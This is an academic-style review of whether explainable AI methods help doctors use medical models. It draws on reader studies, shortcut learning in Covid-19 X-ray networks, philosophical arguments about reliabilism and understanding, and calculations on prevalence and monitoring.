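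Studies of images have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations in dermatologists' own terms as well. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of mole, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, so some of the gain could have come from seeing them again.

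The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, but adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

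Senoner and colleagues, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, report the most encouraging result for Páez's approach. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's answer alone. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Successful use should look like this, so the result suggests that some explanations can produce it in some settings.

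### Convincing explanations

Written explanations may persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports an experiment in which 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Seeing only the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. With a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. Overall, people using the AI were 75.8 per cent accurate, but would have reached 83.3 per cent by copying it every time.

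In the same study, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs in their own words. They too were randomly assigned to different kinds of explanation. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The increase was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7 points), though the difference between these two could be due to chance.

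The physicians were right about one time in nine, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues report that wrong predictions hardly affected it and call the physicians resilient, but a physician who replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would count as unaffected. The results from medical students who did the same task are better evidence. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. Even among physicians, in the group with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

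The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Written explanations kept their advantage over other kinds of explanation even when the AI was wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* suggests a similar benefit. When an AI misdiagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, participants' confidence fell more if they also saw an explanation, but the results varied too much to be sure.

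In the study by Xu and colleagues, one network made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could see the photograph but had no access to how the network reached its answer. Its text may have helped physicians look at the skin more carefully and notice when the described features were missing. If so, they got better at judging the photograph, and could have done so without learning anything about the network. The result is therefore not evidence that they understood the network.

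Citations can persuade doctors in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they were wrong and the assistant was right, they accepted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent if they didn't.

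The danger came when the physicians were right and the assistant was wrong. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing, so the physicians may have changed their answers more often on questions where they were already unsure. A citation also doesn't show why the assistant gave its answer. Chanda and colleagues note that such a system can cite a relevant source that its answer doesn't reflect.

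## From explaining the model to explaining the disease

Suppose an engineer gives a doctor a complete and true explanation of why a model classified her patient's chest X-ray as showing Covid-19. The doctor now has the knowledge that Páez thinks nobody can have, but she may have learned nothing about why the patient is ill.

### The chest X-ray models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether Covid-19 networks relied on laterality markers, the letters on a chest X-ray that show the patient's left or right side. According to Oh and Jin, saliency maps had highlighted these markers. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the markers did influence the networks.

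The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising an image's source. The networks' performance fell by about half on X-rays from new hospitals.

The marker's influence on the output therefore tells us something about how researchers collected the images, but nothing about the patient's lungs.

An obvious remedy is to make the network look only at the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux tried this by using one network to pick out the lungs and another to classify them. Their heat maps showed that areas radiologists considered potentially important also influenced the classifier's output, but they still found bias from the database. A doctor therefore can't assume that the network has found the disease just because the heat map highlights the right area.

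### Two checks that leave out the disease

Oh and Jin argue that the problem is general. They write *f* for the true function that a model is meant to learn, for example the one that takes a patient's X-ray to whether the patient is infected. A network *h* approximates *f*, and an explanation *g* approximates *h*:

f ← h ← g

Researchers check the first link by comparing the network's predictions with what is true of the patients. If the predictions match well enough, the network is reliable. They check the second link by comparing the explanation with the network to see whether the explanation is faithful.

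But researchers who use a network to study a disease usually want to know about the *structure* of *f*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither check uses any information about that structure, since reliability depends only on outcomes and faithfulness depends only on the network. Explaining the network in more detail doesn't help, because even a perfect account of its circuits describes only the network.

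Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In the first, which involves laterality markers, testing exposed the shortcut because it failed in new hospitals. Even then, the saliency maps highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs. People could tell which was irrelevant because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks also used the patient's position, and some of these cues were consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, infected patients hold their shoulders differently from other patients. A network that relies on shoulders will then make the same predictions, and get the same test scores, as one that relies on lungs. Adding another hospital either breaks the pattern, which takes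 us back to the first case, or leaves the two networks as hard to tell apart as before.

A single infected patient with shoulders positioned like a healthy person's would settle the matter, but by assumption no such patient appears. Researchers would have to add signs of infection to an image without moving the shoulders, which requires already knowing what infection looks like. Alternatively, they could find a ward that positions everyone the same way, but they would need to know what would break the link between infection and shoulder position.

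A faithful explanation is still useful here. If it shows that the network relies on shoulders, any radiologist will be suspicious, even though the network has passed every test. But that suspicion depends on what medicine already knows about shoulders and infections. If the explanation pointed to a faint texture that nobody had ever connected with the disease, the radiologist couldn't tell whether it was a discovery or another shortcut. So an explanation is least informative about the disease when it identifies an unfamiliar feature, which is also when researchers would most like to learn from it.

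### A model that is never wrong

In the third case, the model uses no shortcuts and matches the phenomenon on every input. Suppose the body removes half of a drug from the blood every hour, and *f* gives the amount left after four hours. One model halves the starting amount four times, while another divides it by 16. If the patient starts with 80 milligrams, both correctly predict that 5 milligrams will be left, and they also agree for every other starting amount.

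A faithful explanation of the first model describes four halvings, and a faithful explanation of the second describes one division. If two people each took one of these explanations as a description of the body, only the first would be right, even though both had a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Oh and Jin conclude that the first person is only lucky, and that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

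They also consider the reply that researchers could build causal assumptions into the model. For instance, an engineer could require the model to calculate the amount hour by hour. A faithful explanation would then match the body at that level of detail, but only because the engineer built in the hourly steps. The model and the body could still differ at finer levels, since the model multiplies numbers and the kidneys filter blood.

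This argument is convincing about mechanisms, but Oh and Jin overstate it by including counterfactual organisation. If a model correctly predicts what would happen after any dose a doctor might give, we can also use it to work out what would have happened if she had given half as much. On Woodward's account, that is already some causal explanation, and both drug models provide it. Neither shows what happens between the dose and the outcome, such as the effect of kidney failure after two hours.

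If "every input" means every pneumonia patient under usual care, a network could correctly predict which patients will die and still be wrong about what would happen if the hospital sent those with asthma home. To know whether its predictions would hold after such a change, researchers need evidence about what happens when doctors treat patients differently. So Oh and Jin are right that researchers need evidence from outside the model, even if a perfect predictor could be more informative than Oh and Jin allow.

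### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), also thinks outside evidence is what matters, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding the world with a neural network is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to help explain.

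Sullivan's first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a board stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin does not move just because most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions. A *how-actually* explanation would have to identify what segregated a real city, and nobody had the evidence for that when Schelling introduced the model. Later studies of where people want to live provided limited support, which reduced the link uncertainty without anyone having to learn more about how the coins move.

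Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Melanoma.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- **Deep Patient.** Researchers trained this network on the records of over 700,000 patients to predict illnesses ranging from schizophrenia to cancer. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. They suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Link uncertainty is higher here.
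- **Faces.** A third network looked at five photographs each of a gay and a straight person from dating websites. It could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Link uncertainty is very high.

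The networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain the difference.

The comparison supports a weaker claim than that. Doctors know that X-rays can show lung disease, just as they know that moles can show cancer, but the Covid-19 networks still relied on markers. Showing that images contain signs of a disease doesn't show that a particular network uses those signs, and finding out whether it does requires some knowledge of the network. Sullivan accepts that people need to know roughly what a network picks up on, and suggests using saliency maps to find out. But some of these maps don't depend on what the network has learned, and the work of Bassi and Attux suggests that even a sensible-looking map can fail to reveal a bias.

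The melanoma example also explains less about disease than it may seem to. An irregular border is a good reason to remove a mole, so the network may help a doctor explain her decision to the patient. But the border doesn't explain why the patient has cancer, because the irregularity is, if anything, an effect of the cancer.

In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) report a related objection to Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient helps to explain how one model can predict many diseases. The objection is that this is an achievement in prediction and doesn't explain how anybody could come to have one of those diseases. Buijsman and Durán also point out that Schelling's model explains as much as it does because everyone knows the rule that moves the coins, whereas with a neural network people have to find the rule first.

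Sullivan later gives opacity a larger role in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*. She argues that the more harm a mistake could do, the better researchers must test a model against the world, and the more transparent the model must also be. This brings her closer to the critics, at least about medicine.

### What a network can contribute

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), tries to reconcile the optimists and the sceptics. Beisbart starts with a scientist who has trained a successful network, uses it to make a prediction, and knows little else about it. The network's prediction amounts to an argument like this:

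1. The patient's record contains certain values.
2. Patients' outcomes depend on their records in the way that the network computes.
3. So this patient will develop diabetes.

The second premise may be true, but the scientist can't tell whether it contains a law, a cause or a mechanism, or only a useful correlation. She therefore has no explanation of the diabetes that she could state, justify or reason with, even if the network contains one. Weather simulations can also be too complicated to follow, but physicists know these contain the laws of fluid motion because they programmed those laws in.

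Beisbart thinks that reducing link uncertainty wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, since good evidence that a network tracks correlations doesn't make those correlations an explanation. For example, AlphaFold 2 is a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Buijsman and Durán quote biologists who note that it can correctly predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, though in nature the chain would never take that shape without haem, the iron-containing molecule it holds. AlphaFold 2 learned nothing about such attached molecules, so however it arrives at the shape, it leaves out the haem that the real chain needs.

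Researchers do sometimes find a law in a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had already designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws.

Networks can contribute more when scientists run them many times with different inputs. In one climate study, Knüsel and Baumberger used a machine-learning model that was not a neural network, but Beisbart says the same approach would work with one. The model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its inputs included human influences such as greenhouse gases. This suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause.

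The inference is reliable only if two assumptions hold. The model must correctly capture how temperature depends on the inputs, and no input can be a proxy for a cause that the model leaves out. The pneumonia network violates the second assumption because asthma is a proxy for intensive care in its records. A scientist who already knew about the intensive care could avoid the mistake, but she would then already have much of the explanation.

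Even a correct result of this kind identifies only part of the cause. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to show how much can be missing. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy, and in 1797 the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration. But people didn't know what in the lemons worked, so they boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. For more than a century the cure sometimes failed, and no one knew why. The discovery of vitamin C explained both the cure and the failures.

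Beisbart allows that we might learn about causes from predictive success alone. If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it might be reasonable to infer that the network had learned the relevant laws or causes. Oh and Jin would object that another network could predict equally well in a different way. That makes the inference uncertain, but scientists often accept the best available explanation of their evidence without being certain of it. The inference hardly applies to most current medical networks, because their tasks are narrow and correlations could easily account for their success.

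### Saying what is to be explained

Some of the confusion arises because people don't say what they want explained. *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (Durán, 2021) proposes a structure for scientific explanations in medical AI. Such an explanation must identify what is being explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans), and the relation by which one explains the other. Durán doesn't require a particular theory of that relation, and also asks who receives the explanation and in what context. Durán also objects that existing work has long treated classifications as explanations. For example, classifying a mole as malignant doesn't explain why it became malignant.

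Applied to the Covid-19 networks, the structure keeps the two questions apart:

| | The network's output | The patient's illness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The network said "positive" | The patient is short of breath |
| Explanans | The X-ray has a certain marker | The virus has inflamed her lungs |
| Explanatory relation | Swapping the marker changes the output | Inflamed lungs pass less oxygen into the blood |

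A heat map alone fills in none of these boxes. It suggests a possible entry for the explanans on the left, but a reader thinking about the patient may put that entry on the right.

A later chapter by Durán, *Explainable Medical AI* (2025), distinguishes how-explanations from why-explanations and says that researchers have neglected why-explanations. Its examples include explaining why an algorithm recommends a drug dose or judges a mole to be malignant. These explanations are valuable, but they are still about the algorithm. An answer could meet all the requirements of Durán's structure without explaining the patient's cancer. The structure helps people notice this, but they still need medical evidence to fill in the right-hand column.

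### Testing what a model suggests

Boge and Mosig argue that a model can help researchers find such evidence. They treat the output of an XAI method as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test on something other than the model's own data. In a good test, the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results. For example, "the network detects infected lungs" and "the network recognises the source of the image" both predict high accuracy on images from the original sources, but only the second predicts a sharp drop at a new hospital.

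In one of their cases, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours. A map of the network's activity highlighted certain areas, which the researchers guessed were the tumours. They tested this in a separate experiment by staining the tissue itself to show where the tumours were, and the results fitted. But as Boge and Mosig say, the experiment mainly helped people understand the model, because it confirmed what the network had responded to without revealing anything new about how cancer develops.

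Their best case comes from drug research. Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, and some bind to two different ones, which can be useful or harmful. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath wanted to know which features of a molecule make it bind to two proteins. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to tell these molecules from those that bind to only one. They used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered most to the predictions. In several molecules, those atoms together formed caffeine.

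This suggested a chemical hypothesis, that the caffeine part helps such molecules act on both targets. The researchers found laboratory work from 2008 in the literature showing that a different group of molecules containing caffeine acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. The experiments were independent of the model, but chemists had done them years earlier and not to test the hypothesis.

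Boge and Mosig think the only reasonable explanation left is that caffeine is connected with acting on two targets. That seems fair, but it is less clear that caffeine causes a molecule to do so. The molecules in the 2008 study contained other parts, which might have been necessary. The random forests also misclassified nearly all of the few single-target molecules that contained caffeine, so caffeine is probably not enough by itself, unless those molecules have a second target that nobody has found. Boge and Mosig suggest altering the caffeine part to see whether a molecule still acts on both targets, or comparing a large and varied group of molecules that contain caffeine with a group without it.

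The weaknesses of Shapley values matter less here than they would to a doctor reading them as facts about her patient, because the laboratory results would support the hypothesis however the researchers had arrived at it. The researchers also didn't need to understand the rest of the model, since the chemists had measured what the molecules do.

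## Whether a doctor can know and act on an unexplained output

Researchers can take years to test what a model suggests about a disease, but a doctor often has to make a decision about a patient the same day. Doctors don't always need to know why a patient is ill. They treat high blood pressure without knowing its cause in most patients, and they call an illness *idiopathic* if nobody can find its cause. For many treatments, it is enough to know that the patient probably has the condition. A model's output might give a doctor this knowledge even if nobody can explain the output, but philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether it does and when she may act on it.

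### Testing or explaining

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two views of when a doctor is justified in using a black-box model's output. On the *Validation View*, she is justified if the model has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. On the *Explanation View*, she is justified only if she receives a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output.

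The two views conflict over any model that has passed its tests but that nobody can explain. Both could be wrong if doctors need more than test results but can do without an explanation of the output. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose giving doctors an *institutional explanation* of how a system is designed, tested and maintained. For a skin cancer detection model, doctors might learn that the developers trained it mostly on light skin and advise against using it on darker skin, and who checks that it still works.

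### Reliable enough to believe

The Validation View fits well with *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably yields true beliefs. For example, people are usually justified in believing what they see, even if they don't know how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI under the name *computational reliabilism*. They imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They say that if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

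Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable in this sense:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result is an artefact of the model, for example of a poor simplification.
- **Track record.** They look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the subject judge the system and its results.

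Judging whether a system is reliable takes expert knowledge as well as a count of correct answers. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well on an accuracy test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. But experts can reject the system for this reason only if they know that it relies on faces. So even computational reliabilism sometimes requires a rough idea of what information a model uses, though not of how the model uses it.

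Durán and Jongsma also say that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system flags a premature baby as having a raised risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. They agree about the risk, so a more accurate system would not settle their disagreement about treatment.

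### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Supporters of the Validation View often argue that medicine has always relied on things nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary and that careful testing is frequently a better guide to what works than the theories meant to explain it. London also warns that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can harm patients by leaving their diseases undiagnosed. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus. One of the papers they quote lists treatments whose mechanism is partly or entirely unclear, including paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin, many antidepressants and gastric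 bypass surgery.

The comparison with drugs is a good answer to the claim that doctors must always know how their tools work. It supports less than some people who use it think, because a drug trial tests whether patients who get the drug do better than patients who don't, whereas researchers usually validate a model by testing whether its predictions are correct. An equivalent trial of a model would give it to some doctors and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes.

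Accurate advice doesn't always lead to better decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Neither experiment involved doctors, but both show why a hospital can't infer the benefit of a model from its accuracy.

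*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) takes this into account by arguing that trust should rest on validation and on *impact studies*, which measure how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together. It also argues that explanations can do harm. Doctors find it hard not to read them as statements about causes, so they may dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know about the disease. This version of the Validation View is much easier to defend than an appeal to accuracy alone, but it rules out relying on any model that nobody has tested in use.

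Another weakness of the comparison is that a drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with roughly 90 per cent accuracy when the photographs were sharp, well lit and centred. In practice many photographs were not, and the system often couldn't read them, so it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

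Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare their patient with the people in a model's training data, just as they compare a patient with the people in a drug trial. For this, developers have to disclose how they built the model, but nobody has to explain its outputs. The comparison works for differences that doctors already know to look for, such as age and ethnicity. It wouldn't have helped with the lighting in the room unless somebody had realised that lighting mattered.

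### When the patients change

A model can mislead doctors in a new place even if it detects the disease just as well there. Suppose that it gives a positive result for 90 per cent of people who have a disease (its *sensitivity*) and a negative result for 90 per cent of people who don't (its *specificity*). The chance that a patient with a positive result is ill also depends on the *prevalence*, the share of all the patients who have the disease:

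P(ill, given a positive result) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A specialist clinic might have a prevalence of 10 per cent and a family doctor's practice 2 per cent. For 1,000 patients in each, the figures are:

| Prevalence | Ill, with a positive result | Healthy, with a positive result | Chance that a positive patient is ill | Chance that a negative patient is ill |
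|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 0.2% |

The model is right for 90 per cent of patients in both the clinic and the practice. But a doctor who believed every positive result would be right only half the time in the clinic, and less than one time in six in the practice. Her belief therefore comes from a reliable process if we describe the process as "consulting the model", but not if we describe it as "believing its positive results in this practice". Philosophers call this dependence on description the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism.

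The doctor can avoid the mistake if she knows the prevalence. She should believe only that her patient has a 15.5 per cent chance of having the disease, which may be a good reason to order another test. She can know this without an explanation of the output, as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in her practice as they were when the model was tested.

### What monitoring can catch

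A hospital can notice a change in prevalence by counting positive results and following them up. If prevalence falls from 10 to 2 per cent, the share of patients who test positive falls from 18 to 11.6 per cent, and follow-up tests show that fewer of those patients are ill.

It is harder to notice that the model has started to fail. Suppose that prevalence stays at 10 per cent, but a new scanner makes the model miss more than half of the patients who are ill. If the hospital follows up only positive results, it will find 45 ill patients and 90 healthy ones for every 1,000 tested. It would see almost the same numbers, 47 and 95, if the model were still working well and prevalence had fallen to 5.3 per cent. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to follow up some negative results too. About 6.4 per cent of those patients would be ill if the model were failing, compared with 0.6 per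 cent if the disease had become rarer.

Monitoring can even make a harmful model look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and Krijthe (2025) prove that a model can harm patients after a hospital introduces it and still accurately distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. They call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a hospital gives an exhausting treatment to everyone with a certain cancer. Within a year, 30 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die, as do 10 of 100 with slow-growing ones. A model learns these rates correctly. Doctors see the higher figure, decide that treating fast-growing tumours is hopeless, and stop. Deaths among those patients then rise to 60 of 100, so the model is still right that they are at higher risk.

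The chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived, counting ties as half, has risen from 0.66 to 0.77. By this measure the model has improved, although 30 more patients have died. A hospital that compared predicted deaths with actual ones would notice something was wrong, because the model predicted 30 deaths and there were 60. But if engineers then retrained the model on the new records, it would predict 60 deaths and match the actual number again. To see the harm, people would have to know that the model predicts what happens to patients under their current treatment, which they can know without looking at the model's weights.

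Other problems require knowing what the model relies on. Monitoring finds a failure only after the model has made mistakes about real patients. Only someone who knew that the pneumonia model relied on asthma could foresee that its scores would be wrong after a change in who gets intensive care.

Errors in rare groups are also hard to notice. Suppose that 1 patient in 500 is pregnant, and that the hospital uses a model on 1,000 patients a month. If the model is wrong about 30 per cent of pregnant patients, rather than the 10 per cent its developers promised, it will make about seven mistakes a year on them instead of two or three. The hospital will notice the difference only if someone counts pregnant patients separately, and nobody can count every possible group. An engineer could find the problem in an afternoon by altering the pregnancy entry in a few thousand records.

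This is a good reason to investigate what a model relies on before a hospital uses it. But the engineer can do this once, on behalf of every doctor who uses the model. It doesn't follow that each doctor needs an explanation of each output, as the Explanation View requires.

### High stakes and lucky beliefs

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor can lack knowledge even if a model is reliable and its output is true. In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system works well, but such systems can malfunction, he can't check whether this output is correct, and the stakes are high. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that if his belief is true, he is right by luck and therefore doesn't have knowledge.

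Schmidt and colleagues defend this with a version of the *safety* condition, roughly that people know something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the minute it shows has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it, since a minute later she would have been wrong. A system that works is more like a working clock, from which people can learn the time even though clocks sometimes stop. They therefore assess safety relative to the doctor's perspective, from which his belief could easily be false despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

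This standard may be too strict. It would be strange to deny that a doctor knows her patient's potassium level when she reads it on a laboratory report, even though she can't check it herself either and the machine that measured it could have malfunctioned. She seems to know it because laboratories regularly test their machines on samples with known values, and because she can send another sample if a result looks odd. Running an opaque model again on the same record doesn't help, because it will normally repeat the same mistake, but a hospital could test the model every morning on cases with known answers or compare it with another model trained on different data. Like an explanation, these checks can reveal that an output is wrong. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have a strong case against models that nobody checks, but their case against opacity itself is weaker.

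It is also unclear that high stakes affect what a doctor knows, because they may affect only what she should do. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to patients whose cancer would otherwise return, and does harm H to patients whose cancer would not. If p is the probability that the cancer will return, then treating is better on average when

p > H / (B + H).

If a treatment's harm is a ninth of its benefit, the doctor should treat any patient whose risk is above 10 per cent, and if the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50 per cent. She should therefore give a patient with a 30 per cent risk the mild treatment but not the harsh one, although she knows the same thing in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that an unchecked output doesn't even tell her that the risk is 30 per cent. That is a fair reply, but it is again about whether anyone has checked the model.

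### Disagreeing with a model

According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), opacity weakens doctors' ability to test outputs against their own knowledge and experience. This matters most when they disagree with a model. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) describe a doctor who plans to give one treatment when a model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She changes her mind, and will know to consider the disposition in future. Lim and colleagues call this *critical engagement*, and say that it can also lead a doctor to reject a recommendation, if she spots that the model has made a rare mistake.

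If the model is opaque, she has to choose between overriding something more reliable than she is and abandoning her judgement without knowing what is wrong with it. Suppose that there are two possible treatments, that she picks the right one 80 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

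Deferring to the model is the better choice for the doctor, but she would give up a correct judgement in 31 per cent of disagreements. An explanation would be very valuable if it helped her recognise those cases. Experiments with clinicians have so far produced little evidence that explanations do this. Lim and colleagues think better design and training could change that.

Their claim is weaker than the Explanation View. They say that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, and that a hospital has to weigh it against accuracy. They count a post-hoc explanation as transparent only if it matches the model very closely, and they accept that the most accurate models may have no explanation that is both this close and understandable to a person.

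The doctor may not need to know the model's actual reasons if someone can give her good reasons for its recommendation. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that support it, and concludes that people can trust a model whose outputs are justifiable even if nobody can explain them. Lim and colleagues are wary of using a second AI system to produce the justifications. They compare it to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones, so that patients learn nothing from the speeches. They add that if the second system could reliably justify only good recommendations, one might wonder why the hospital didn't use it to make the recommendations.

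### Explaining a treatment to a patient

Holm's own argument for the Explanation View concerns patients. In *shared decision-making*, doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment that fits what the patient cares about. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts and lists the side effects. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is very accurate, but can't say why it rates this operation as more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks this is too little information for a shared decision.

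Holm allows that accuracy may be enough for decisions of other kinds. Funer (2022) similarly argues in *Accuracy and Interpretability* that decisions involving value judgements require more insight into how an output came about. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a set of interviews with healthcare staff in the UK, a senior doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without being able to see the logic behind it.

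A patient who asks why she should lose both breasts is asking about her cancer, not about the software. Telling her that the system gave weight to a certain gene variant helps only if the doctor also knows, from medical research, that the variant raises the risk of cancer in the other breast. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that XAI methods can at best describe what caused an output, and that people who mistake these descriptions for a decision-maker's reasons may rely on a system too much. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors need to be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works.

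A patient can also make an informed choice without knowing the mechanism. If a trial had shown that 90 per cent of women like her survive for ten years after the larger operation and 85 per cent after a smaller one, she could weigh the difference against the harms of the larger operation. A bare recommendation doesn't let her do this, because it leaves out both the figures and the goal the developers set for the system. Bjerring and Busch's patient might care less about living as long as possible than the developers assumed. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should show several suitable treatments with their risks, which would address much of Holm's concern without making the system less opaque.

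### Explicability as a principle

Doctors also have to answer for their decisions. In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed that AI should follow the four traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice). They added a *principle of explicability*, which requires that people can understand how a system works and tell who is responsible for it working that way. In their view, this principle enables people to apply the others. If nobody understands a model, it may neglect some group of patients for years, and it will be hard to hold anyone accountable. According to Adams, a European Commission expert group adopted the principle in its guidelines on trustworthy AI.

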